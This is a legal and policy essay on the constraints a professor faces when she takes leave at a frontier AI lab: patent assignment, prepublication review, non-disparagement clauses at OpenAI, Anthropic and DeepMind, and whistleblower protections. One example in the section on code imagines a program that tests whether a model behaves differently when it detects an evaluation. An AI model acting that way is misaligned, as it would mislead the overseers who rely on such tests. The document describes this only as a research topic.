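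The justices did not review the Federal Circuit's reading of the two forms. Three of them doubted it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011). Under an older rule, Stanford would have won because Holodniy signed its form first. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the Federal Circuit had made too much of a slight difference in wording. But the Federal Circuit has kept to its approach. In *Omni MedSci v. Apple* (2021), a University of Michigan professor had filed patent applications during an unpaid leave to start a company. Under the university's bylaws, such patents "shall be the property of the University", but the court held that these words did not transfer them automatically.

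### What the two forms mean for a professor on leave

Holodniy was a visitor to Cetus, not an employee, and signed a form to get in. A professor might pay as little attention as he did to the paperwork for a short visit to an AI lab. She also may not know who will eventually be able to enforce her promise. Cetus sold its rights within three years, and the form determined the outcome of a lawsuit 20 years after he signed it.

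Some universities, including the University of California, responded to the case by changing their forms to "hereby assign". That protects them from what happened to Stanford, but a professor who assigned her future inventions to her university ten years ago may have nothing left to give the lab. That depends on how far the university's claim extends to work she does on leave without its money or equipment. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Supreme Court Holds That Bayh-Dole Act Does Not Override Third-Party IP Agreements*, advises universities to monitor the agreements their researchers sign with outsiders. The simplest solution is for the university and the lab to agree in writing, before the leave starts, which projects belong to whom.

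An ordinary employment agreement covers what a professor creates during the job, but a clause like Cetus's, with the words "as a consequence of", could also cover an idea she has on campus a year after her leave because of something she learned at the lab. California law limits such clauses for former employees. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), the Federal Circuit applied that law and refused to enforce a clause claiming inventions that an engineer made after leaving his employer and without using its confidential information. A professor whose contract names another state's law can't count on the same result.

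Few safety papers lead to patents, so disputes would more often be about using a method. A company that owns a patented method can try to stop a university from using it even for pure research, because American courts read the research exemption very narrowly. The company could still let her publish a description of the method. Holodniy's paper with his Cetus colleagues came out even though Cetus had a claim to everything he invented there.

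### Code, data and drafts

Code is probably the hardest thing to separate. Suppose the professor wrote a program on campus that tests whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, then spent a year improving it at the lab. According to Yockey, many universities claim software that staff develop with significant university resources, so the original may not have been hers to bring. The lab owns the improvements. If she had released the original under an open licence before her leave, both sides could use that version, including after she returned. To use the improvements back on campus, she would have to rewrite them without copying, and her version might still contain confidential ideas.

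The rules for data are simpler but stricter. Columbia University's policy, which Yockey quotes, gives the university ownership of research data. Researchers who leave can usually take copies, but the originals stay unless the university approves a transfer. A lab is unlikely to be more generous with its training data or its users' conversations, so a professor may return with a finished argument but no right to the data that supports it.

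Much of a researcher's work is now also in conversation logs, collections of prompts and fine-tuned models, which are existing models she has trained further for a particular purpose. Yockey proposes that professors who move between universities should keep their prompts and logs, because these serve as research notes. They could also take their fine-tuned models, though the old university would keep a free licence to use them. They could not take regulated data such as student records. The proposal is for universities, and there is no sign that a frontier lab would accept it. A professor who discusses her paper with the lab's internal model should assume that the record stays at the lab.

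The lab's copyright in a draft protects its wording and graphs but not its ideas or facts. A professor can therefore write a new paper on the same subject in her own words without infringing that copyright. If the facts aren't public, though, the nondisclosure agreement still covers them however she phrases them.

### How prepublication review works

She can avoid most of these problems by getting the paper approved while she is still at the lab. The labs keep most of their internal rules private, but the basic sequence at a company that reviews research starts with the author showing a draft to her manager, who decides whether it is worthwhile for the company. Lawyers then check it for trade secrets and patentable ideas. Security staff may read it if it concerns safeguards or dangerous abilities, and communications or policy staff may want to see anything likely to attract the press. In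 a small team, one person might do several of these jobs.

Each reviewer has a different reason to object, and some reasons justify only a short wait. A patent lawyer, for example, may ask the author to hold the paper until the company has filed an application, because in most countries publishing first can destroy the right to a patent. A security reviewer may want a few weeks to fix a weakness that the paper describes. Worries about helping competitors or harming the company's reputation can last for years.

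Delay would be the mildest outcome for the paper on the failed method. The whole result would still come out eventually, but another group may publish it first, and a student who needs a publication to get a job may not be able to wait.

Deletions are harder to judge. If the reviewers remove the size of the model and the amount of training data, the paper is still true but less useful, because readers learn that the method failed on "a large model" but can't tell whether it would fail on theirs. The paper may mislead people if the reviewers remove the one experiment in which the company's own product did badly. The professor can refuse to put her name on that version, but she can't publish the deleted part.

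If the lab refuses to approve a paper, the result stays confidential, so the professor can't publish it or describe it in a talk. A reviewer who keeps asking for revisions can have much the same effect, and papers delayed this way wouldn't appear in a count of rejections.

### Google DeepMind's rules

The most detailed public account of a frontier lab's review is a Financial Times article of April 2025. Seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind told the newspaper that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research To Give Google an Edge* (2025). Papers about generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Two people said researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

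Some of DeepMind's objections had little to do with secrets. Three former researchers said it was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also blocked some work on the vulnerabilities of other companies' systems, to avoid appearing "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identifies those systems as OpenAI's models. Comparing the safety of several companies' models is an obvious project for an academic, but under these rules it might meet objections whichever model did worst.

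DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research and acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. DeepMind defended the new rules as a balance between advancing research and protecting its strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. According to the Financial Times, a person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

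The scientists were anonymous, and some had left the company unhappy. But there were seven of them, and DeepMind did not dispute that it had tightened the rules. The accounts don't include how many papers the company delayed or refused, or how many of those concerned safety. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the change the end of an era of openness in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). That seems a bit strong, since DeepMind continued to publish a great deal.

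A six-month embargo could take up half of a visiting professor's one-year leave. If she finishes an experiment in the spring, the embargo may end after she has gone home and no longer has a manager to push the paper through the remaining approvals. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer". A gap in publications probably wouldn't end a tenured professor's career, but it might end that of a postdoctoral researcher who comes with her.

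### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A dispute at OpenAI concerned findings that would be of little use to a competitor. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to WIRED's reporting, which eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises. At least one other member of his team left. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on economic harms, including job losses, and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

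OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that people therefore expected it to take responsibility for outcomes.

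Kwon's message can be read as a promise to fix the problems that the research finds, or as a reason to hold back findings until the company has an answer to them, which an academic economist would find hard to accept. The team's place in the company makes the second reading easier to believe. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose background is in political damage control. However, the two summaries of WIRED's article describe pressure on which topics the team worked on and how it presented the results, which is harder to prove than a refusal to publish. Neither summary identifies a particular paper that OpenAI stopped.

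Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a similar complaint under his own name a year earlier, when he left in October 2024. He wrote that outsiders and colleagues examined the company's output from so many angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". But in the same post he called some limits on publishing in industry reasonable and said he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy.

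Less is known about Anthropic's review of staff papers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about job losses, and eWeek cites this to contrast the company with OpenAI. But Amodei doesn't need anyone's approval to speak, so his warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's researchers may publish.

The changes that became public in late 2026 concerned other restrictions. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has begun to leave a ban on criticism out of new DeepMind contracts. That change doesn't necessarily affect who approves papers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

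### Unfinished papers and student co-authors

If the duty to submit drafts appears only in the lab's staff policy, it probably lapses when the professor leaves. A contract can require her to submit anything related to the company's business for a year after leaving, or indefinitely. If her contract has no such term, the lab can't insist on reading her papers, but it can still sue her if one of them reveals confidential information, so she has to decide for herself what is safe to publish.

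She may choose to send the lab a draft anyway. Written clearance would protect her if the lab changed its mind later. But the lab may object to passages she was free to publish, and publishing despite a written objection feels riskier than publishing without one. She could ask for a deadline after which silence counts as consent, but a lab that owes her nothing may not agree.

She would need permission to take the half-finished paper's draft, code and graphs with her, and then clearance for the final text. Both are much easier to get before she leaves, while she still has colleagues who want the paper to appear. If some of those colleagues are co-authors, they will have to put the paper through the lab's review even if her own duty to do so has ended. The lab could also finish the paper without her. Academic custom would still entitle her to credit for her share of the work, but not to a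 veto.

If the student has never worked for the lab, she has probably signed nothing, and Yockey notes that students generally keep the rights in their own coursework. She can publish her own experiments on public models without asking the lab. But once the professor adds a paragraph based on the lab's results, the student can't safely publish the paper without the lab's consent, and she may not know it. If she interned at the lab, she probably has her own agreement to comply with.

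A professor can hold a journal article until the lab clears it, but a student's thesis usually has a deadline, and Stanford, for example, does not accept secret theses. It would be safest to keep the student's work in a separate paper that makes sense without the lab's results. The professor could then publish the lab material if the lab ever clears it.

### Two benchmarks

Universities already accept some prepublication review by research sponsors, within the short time limits described earlier. When that time is up, the researchers can publish the paper even if the sponsor dislikes its conclusion.

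American intelligence agencies are at the other extreme. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical book about the American withdrawal from South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. Although the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, the Supreme Court held in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had broken his duty to the agency. It awarded the government all his profits and upheld an order to submit his future writing for review. Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens compared the promise to a noncompete, which courts enforce only as far as it is reasonable.

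| | Research sponsor at Harvard or Stanford | Google DeepMind, according to the 2025 reports | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a paper may wait | 30 days at Harvard, 90 at Stanford | Six months if it is "strategic" | 30 days for a reply, under a 1972 appeals court ruling |
| Grounds for objecting | The sponsor's confidential information | Competition and the company's image, among others | Classified information |
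| Can the reviewer stop the paper? | No | Yes | Only the classified parts, and the author can go to court |
| After the author leaves | Covers only the sponsored project | Not public | Lasts for life |

DeepMind's embargo is twice the longest delay that Stanford normally accepts and six times Harvard's limit. The lab's power to refuse publication matters more than the longer wait. A lab has more freedom to refuse than the CIA, which may not withhold approval merely because a book is embarrassing. But the CIA's power lasts longer, and in practice its reviews often run well past 30 days.

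A lab could write lifelong review into a contract, but it couldn't rely on *Snepp* to enforce the clause, because the Court based its decision on national security and the special trust that the government places in intelligence officers. A California court would probably ask whether the clause kept the professor from practising her profession, as in *Brown*. The Supreme Court's main remedy was to take the profits from the publication, which would also do little to deter an academic from publishing a journal article, since it earns none. A popular book about her two years at the lab might earn profits that the lab could take.

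## Non-disparagement clauses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A professor's book about her two years at a lab would probably contain opinions as well as facts. Her NDA ordinarily would not forbid criticisms based only on newspapers and the company's published papers, but a non-disparagement clause could.

| What she says | NDA | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Their published safety report leaves out the failure rate, and that's inexcusable." | No breach | Probably a breach |
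| A neutral description of an unpublished training method | Breach | No breach |
| "Their unreleased model is wonderful." | Breach | No breach |
| "The unpublished tests I saw there were sloppy." | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| A paper that ranks five companies' models on a public safety test and puts the lab last | No breach | Depends on the wording |

A non-disparagement clause can bar a professor from making even true statements about a lab, whereas a libel claim normally requires a false one. OpenAI's 2024 General Release listed "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements alongside defamatory ones. It covered them only if the speaker made them "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a professor who ranked the lab last could argue that she only meant to inform her readers. But it applied to statements to any third party, which would include a student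 who asks her in private whether to take a job there.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Several well-known safety researchers left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, and former staff said very little about why. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper published a possible explanation. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff for life from criticising the company. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents that show how the arrangement worked.

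OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity. The documents of the holding company that managed the units required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose the units they had already earned. In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily gives up the right to sue over anything that happened in the job, so someone who read the equity documents carefully when joining would probably have expected to sign nothing more.

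The document she received on leaving went much further. By signing it, she promised not to disparage OpenAI, recruit its staff or interfere with its relationships with investors and suppliers. She also promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". If she broke these promises, she would be liable for any damages the company incurred.

A contract normally requires each side to give something. OpenAI offered the vested equity, which staff thought they already owned. Vox explains that they didn't expect the company to take it back, any more than they expected it to reclaim last year's salary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back equity "egregious and unusual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that some employees objected to the link between criticism and their shares.

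OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people signed. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's staff can sell their shares. He would keep his units but might never be able to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not taken them away.

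Keeping the agreement secret made its other terms more effective. A former employee who had signed it could not warn a professor considering a job at OpenAI about the exit papers, and the public could easily mistake enforced silence for contentment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign in April 2024, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His original NDA still applied, but he had never promised to keep the exit agreement secret.

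The company's position changed quickly once the agreement became public:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signs the holding company's incorporation documents, which give OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity |
| 17 May 2024 | Piper reveals the lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity |
| 18 May 2024 | Altman apologises, says OpenAI has never taken back anyone's vested equity and says he did not know about the provision |
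| 22 May 2024 | Piper publishes the leaked documents, and OpenAI announces that it will drop the clause and release most former staff |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI sends notices to former employees |

Altman's claim not to have known is hard to assess. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that he did. His signature was on the incorporation papers, but chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is harder to excuse. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet Vox reported that he had signed a separation letter with a plain one-sentence instruction to sign a release within 60 days if the recipient wanted to keep her units.

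### What the May 2024 notices left in force

In its message to former staff, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg. This promise covered people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. A professor who has left since then should not have been asked to sign one, unless she negotiated special terms or OpenAI has quietly brought the clause back.

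The release from the old clauses did not apply where the non-disparagement promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. Only someone with bargaining power is likely to get such a promise, so the exception probably affected senior people most. A famous professor who had negotiated one could have remained bound after her junior colleagues were released.

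The notices also varied. Some recipients learned that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. At least one person who had worked there in 2017, before staff received equity, got a message releasing him only from the promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff. The original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was uncertain. If OpenAI sued a former employee who had relied on such an email, a court might well hold the company to its word, but the employee would first have to pay for a legal defense.

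It was also unclear whether people released from their non-disparagement clauses could say so. The former employee from 2017 noticed that he could now criticise OpenAI but might still not be allowed to disclose that he had once been barred from doing so. He wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it, but others may not have asked.

OpenAI kept its control over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This addressed people who joined a competitor, but the spokesperson did not promise the same treatment to people who criticised OpenAI, and the incorporation documents still gave the company absolute discretion over who could sell. A professor with unsold units might therefore have remained cautious after her release from the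 non-disparagement clause. Her ordinary duties of confidentiality also stayed in place.

### How many people signed

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. At the end of May 2024, a group of outside critics tried to estimate the number by listing former staff from public information. They found more than 500 names and reasoned that most had probably signed, because refusing would have put so much money at risk.

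The figure is therefore a count of people who may have signed the agreement. The list was incomplete, which would make the figure too low, but it also included people who had never received the agreement. Three people whom the critics had singled out for their jobs in AI policy or safety testing replied that they had not signed it. After those corrections, the list still contained several people whose work was to evaluate or help regulate AI companies.

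Only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, and the critics suspected the company had sent its notices selectively. Piper disagreed. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the notices went out, and all of them later told her they had been released. Nobody had contacted her to complain of being left out, and she thought most people who got such an email wouldn't post about it. Her sample was small, and people who talk to journalists may not be typical, but her explanation seems more likely than OpenAI secretly excluding many people without anyone leaking it.

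Signatories of the release differed on how much the clause had affected them. One of them, Beth Barnes, went on to found METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She wrote that the threat of financial penalties had never influenced her decisions and that she had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. But she wanted to be known for keeping her agreements, partly so that labs would trust her with confidential information, and she thought signing had probably made some difference.

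Barnes also thought other pressures mattered more. The NDA already barred criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. A lab could also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted people to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners. These pressures all apply to a professor who hopes to keep working with the lab's models, and they would remain if the company deleted the clause.

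Another former employee who had signed doubted that people in policy jobs felt very constrained, since officials usually avoid attacking individual companies anyway. He disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI. The critics answered that when an official says nothing against a company, the public can't tell whether she is being diplomatic or keeping an undisclosed promise.

### Anthropic's agreements

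In the summer of 2024, a critic of Anthropic wrote that, according to private information, the company had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they had to keep secret, and had offered at least one person a significant sum to sign. He said he knew of no threats to vested equity.

Several current and former Anthropic employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. The denials from current staff were weak evidence, because employees may not see their exit papers until they leave, as happened at OpenAI. One former employee said that Anthropic had never offered her such an agreement, which was better evidence, but only about her own case.

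Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed part of the claim. He wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had decided the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against someone who raised safety concerns.

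Severance is money that a company pays when it ends someone's job, usually in return for a release of legal claims. Offering new money for silence puts less pressure on a person than threatening to take away what she has already earned, because she can refuse and be no worse off. If she accepts, the effect on public debate may be much the same. There is a case for a narrow agreement in which a company that dismissed someone for good reason pays her not to complain publicly about the dismissal. Such an agreement would not need to ban all criticism for life or require her to keep the promise secret.

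A professor whose leave ends on schedule normally gets no severance, so she is unlikely to have signed this kind of agreement. If she worked for Anthropic before mid-2024 under a contract from outside the United States, she may want to check it for a non-disparagement clause. McCandlish's promise not to enforce these clauses was also limited to safety, so whether it protects a professor who criticises, for example, Anthropic's treatment of authors depends on how broadly the company interprets "safety".

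### The 2026 protest at Google DeepMind

The latest dispute began with Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on electricity grids. She joined Google DeepMind in London in 2023 and resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had not worked on those contracts. Much of what she criticized was already public, including the existence of a classified agreement with the Pentagon, which Google had announced in April.

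Her contract forbade her to make that criticism. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Liguori told the BBC that she was, in principle, barred from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to disregard the restriction. In an interview for Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she encouraged other employees to speak out and argued that the boundaries people perceive are not always the real ones.

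Her colleagues in Britain began reading their own contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) mentions a second researcher who resigned that month for similar reasons. On 3 November The Washington Post reported that staff were pressing Google to remove the clause. The newspaper had seen one contract in which the non-disparagement duty continued indefinitely after the job ended, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the report. One of two current employees who spoke to the Post anonymously said that dozens of people had joined a discussion of the clause on an internal platform. Some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

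Google effectively confirmed the clause by explaining how it had changed it. The other evidence, one contract and two anonymous employees, would be rather thin by itself. A spokesperson said the company had recently updated its terms for new staff and removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment. An executive told employees that Google did not apply the restriction to people who had left. Google has not disclosed how many people have the old terms. The accounts concern staff in Britain, so they don't establish what DeepMind's American employees sign.

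The employees want Google to change the existing contracts as well. A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting it because, as with OpenAI's emails, a later manager could take a different view. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one of the anonymous employees told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's spokesperson replied that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club. British whistleblowing law protects some reports regardless of the clause, but not criticism in general.

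DeepMind's clause was in the employment contract, whereas OpenAI's staff first saw theirs when they left. A professor can read a clause in the contract and try to negotiate it before she gives up a year of teaching, but she can't escape it later by refusing to sign exit papers, the way Kokotajlo did at OpenAI.

The change for new hires helps a professor who takes full-time leave and then returns to her university, because her duty not to criticise the company should end with the job. It helps much less if she divides her week between DeepMind and a university. The accounts describe only the removal of the post-employment restriction, so a ban on criticism during employment presumably remains. A professor who keeps a part-time post at the lab for ten years may be unable to criticise Google in her lectures throughout that time.

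### What a professor's silence is worth

After these disputes it is tempting to conclude that a returned professor's silence says nothing at all about the lab. The argument goes like this:

1. She may have promised not to criticise the lab.
2. If she did, she may not be allowed to admit it.
3. Anyone who has made such a promise will keep quiet, whatever she thinks.
4. So outsiders can learn nothing from her silence.

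A professor's likelihood of having signed a non-disparagement clause depends on where and when she worked. An employee who left OpenAI with vested equity in early 2024 very probably signed one, though OpenAI has probably released her since. Someone who left OpenAI in 2025 probably never saw the clause. At Anthropic, the people most likely to have signed are those who took severance before mid-2024. At DeepMind, they are British staff on the older contracts.

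OpenAI's threat to withhold equity worked only on people who had some. Many start-ups let employees earn no shares until they have worked there for a year, so a professor on a short leave may have none for the company to withhold. A contractor may never receive any, as in Scott Aaronson's case. But some of OpenAI's earliest staff signed non-disparagement clauses without having equity, so a professor without equity may still be bound by one. She does have less reason to sign an exit agreement and, apart from a possible claim for damages, less to lose if she breaks one.

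Before May 2024, OpenAI's agreement barred a professor who had signed it from admitting that she had promised not to criticise the company. It is less convincing to assume such secrecy now, because Anthropic allows people to disclose their agreements and Liguori has described hers in several interviews. A journalist or student can therefore ask a professor directly, "Have you signed anything that stops you criticising the lab?" She might decline to answer for other reasons, but most people who haven't signed such an agreement would presumably say no.

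Some people who sign still speak out, as Liguori did, and Barnes thought her agreement left her some room to do so. But the clause does make criticism less likely, and silence has other causes too. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published a letter calling for more freedom to warn the public, but they offered few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to a possible explanation in the letter itself, the agreements that staff had signed. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, and his only specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. He had refused the non-disparagement clause, so it can't explain why he didn't say more. His NDA might explain it, or he may not have known of anything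 worse.

Some invented numbers help to show what silence is worth. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious problem that its visiting professors know about. If there is one, each professor will speak up with a probability of 40% if she is free to criticise the lab, but only 5% if she has signed a non-disparagement clause. If there is no problem, they all stay quiet. The outsider can then use Bayes' rule to update her estimate when nobody speaks:

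| | Professors free to criticise | Professors under a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem after one stays silent | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of a problem after ten stay silent | 0.6% | 37% |

On these assumptions, the silence of ten professors bound by a clause is about as reassuring as the silence of one who is free to talk. The 0.6% figure is far too optimistic because it assumes the ten decide independently. If they all rely on the lab for computing power, or have the same NDA, they may all keep quiet for the same reason. Still, the silence of people who are known to be free to talk provides some reassurance, so the argument's conclusion is too strong.

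The clause also makes praise less informative. A professor who may not criticize a lab can be sincere when she praises its safety team, but her listeners can't know whether she is leaving out criticism. If she thinks well of the lab, she therefore has her own reason to want the clause removed.

One response is for people who aren't bound by a non-disparagement clause to say so publicly. The critics who compiled the list of OpenAI's former staff proposed this in 2024, borrowing the idea from "warrant canaries". Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrived, the company could delete the statement without mentioning the demand, and readers who noticed could infer what had happened. Similarly, the more former employees declare that they are free of such clauses, the more noticeable the silence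 of others becomes.

Few people publicly declared in 2024 that they were free of a non-disparagement clause. Some had never heard of the idea, some didn't want attention, and some were unsure whether they could mention their agreement. A missing declaration is therefore only weak evidence that someone is bound. An old declaration can also mislead, because the professor may have since signed a consulting contract with such a clause.

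A returning professor could post a short, dated statement on her university web page. In it, she might name the lab, give the dates she worked there, and say whether she has promised not to criticise it, whether she still holds equity and whether the lab reviews her papers. If she has made such a promise and may disclose it, the statement still helps readers discount her silence and her praise. She should also mention her NDA, because even if she is free to criticise the lab, she may not be free to disclose her evidence.

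## What confidentiality agreements cannot forbid

A professor who can't publish her evidence may still be able to take it to the authorities. Several laws shield such reports, or protected disclosures, even if she has signed an NDA or a non-disparagement clause. To find out whether a particular law protects her, she has to answer four questions:

1. Who is speaking? Whistleblower laws usually cover employees, but many leave out contractors, and few mention unpaid visitors.
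2. What is she reporting? Usually it has to be a suspected breach of the law. Only some statutes cover a danger that is legal.
3. Whom is she telling? Regulators normally qualify, and managers often do. Journalists, students and the readers of a journal seldom do.
4. What does she believe? She generally needs reasonable grounds for her suspicion, but she doesn't have to turn out to be right.

Whether the law protects a professor's disclosure can depend on whom she tells. She might safely tell California's attorney general that a lab covered up an accident, then break her NDA by describing the same accident at a conference.

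Legislators wrote most of these laws for people who fear losing their jobs. A professor back on campus has a job the lab can't take away, so she has more reason to worry about a lawsuit, her unsold shares or her research group's access to the lab's models, and some of the laws do little about those risks.

### Telling an official a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act has an exception for whistleblowers. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The September 2025 copy of the Code has the same wording.

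The exception covers any "individual", so former staff, contractors and visiting academics all qualify. It also lets a professor tell a lawyer what she knows before deciding whether to report it, which may be its most useful feature for someone who isn't sure whether she has seen a crime.

It covers only American officials, so a report to the European Commission doesn't qualify. It also removes liability only under trade-secret law and doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. American courts often won't enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime, but she would be relying on a judge's view of public policy.

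Employers must mention this immunity in any contract that covers confidential information, or refer to a staff policy on reporting suspected violations. The Act counts contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose. A company that omits the notice can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the person it failed to notify.

### The SEC rule and the complaint about OpenAI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact its staff about a possible securities violation. Its Rule 21F-17 covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, in order to prevent that contact. The rule was in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It isn't limited to employees, according to Kramer Levin's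 *SEC whistleblower protection rule not restricted to employee whistleblowers*, so it should also help former staff, contractors and unpaid visitors.

A company can break the rule just by imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody keeps quiet because of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. The SEC has also fined a privately held company, according to the Whistleblowers Blog, so being private doesn't exempt a lab from the rule.

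In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and they wrote to its chair on 1 July asking for an investigation. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises their main allegations:

- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities.
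- Staff had to keep violations confidential.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers, which can reach 30% of a penalty.

A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. Any such request would suggest that staff thought they needed permission. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has not penalised the company over them.

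The rule helps only with securities violations. Misleading investors about a model's safety could be one, but releasing a dangerous model after telling investors the truth about it probably isn't.

### US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. Unusually, this right can protect public statements, including those to the press. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a company can break the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board often reverses itself when a new president changes its membership, so a professor shouldn't rely too heavily on that decision.

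The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is, roughly, someone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct other workers, so a professor who leads a research team at a lab may well be one. Unpaid visitors aren't covered either, because they aren't employees. Former employees can generally still rely on the Act if they weren't supervisors.

Researchers who complain together that managers punish people for raising concerns are talking about working conditions, but if they call the company's model dangerous, a court may see that as an attack on its product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets that criticised its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute.

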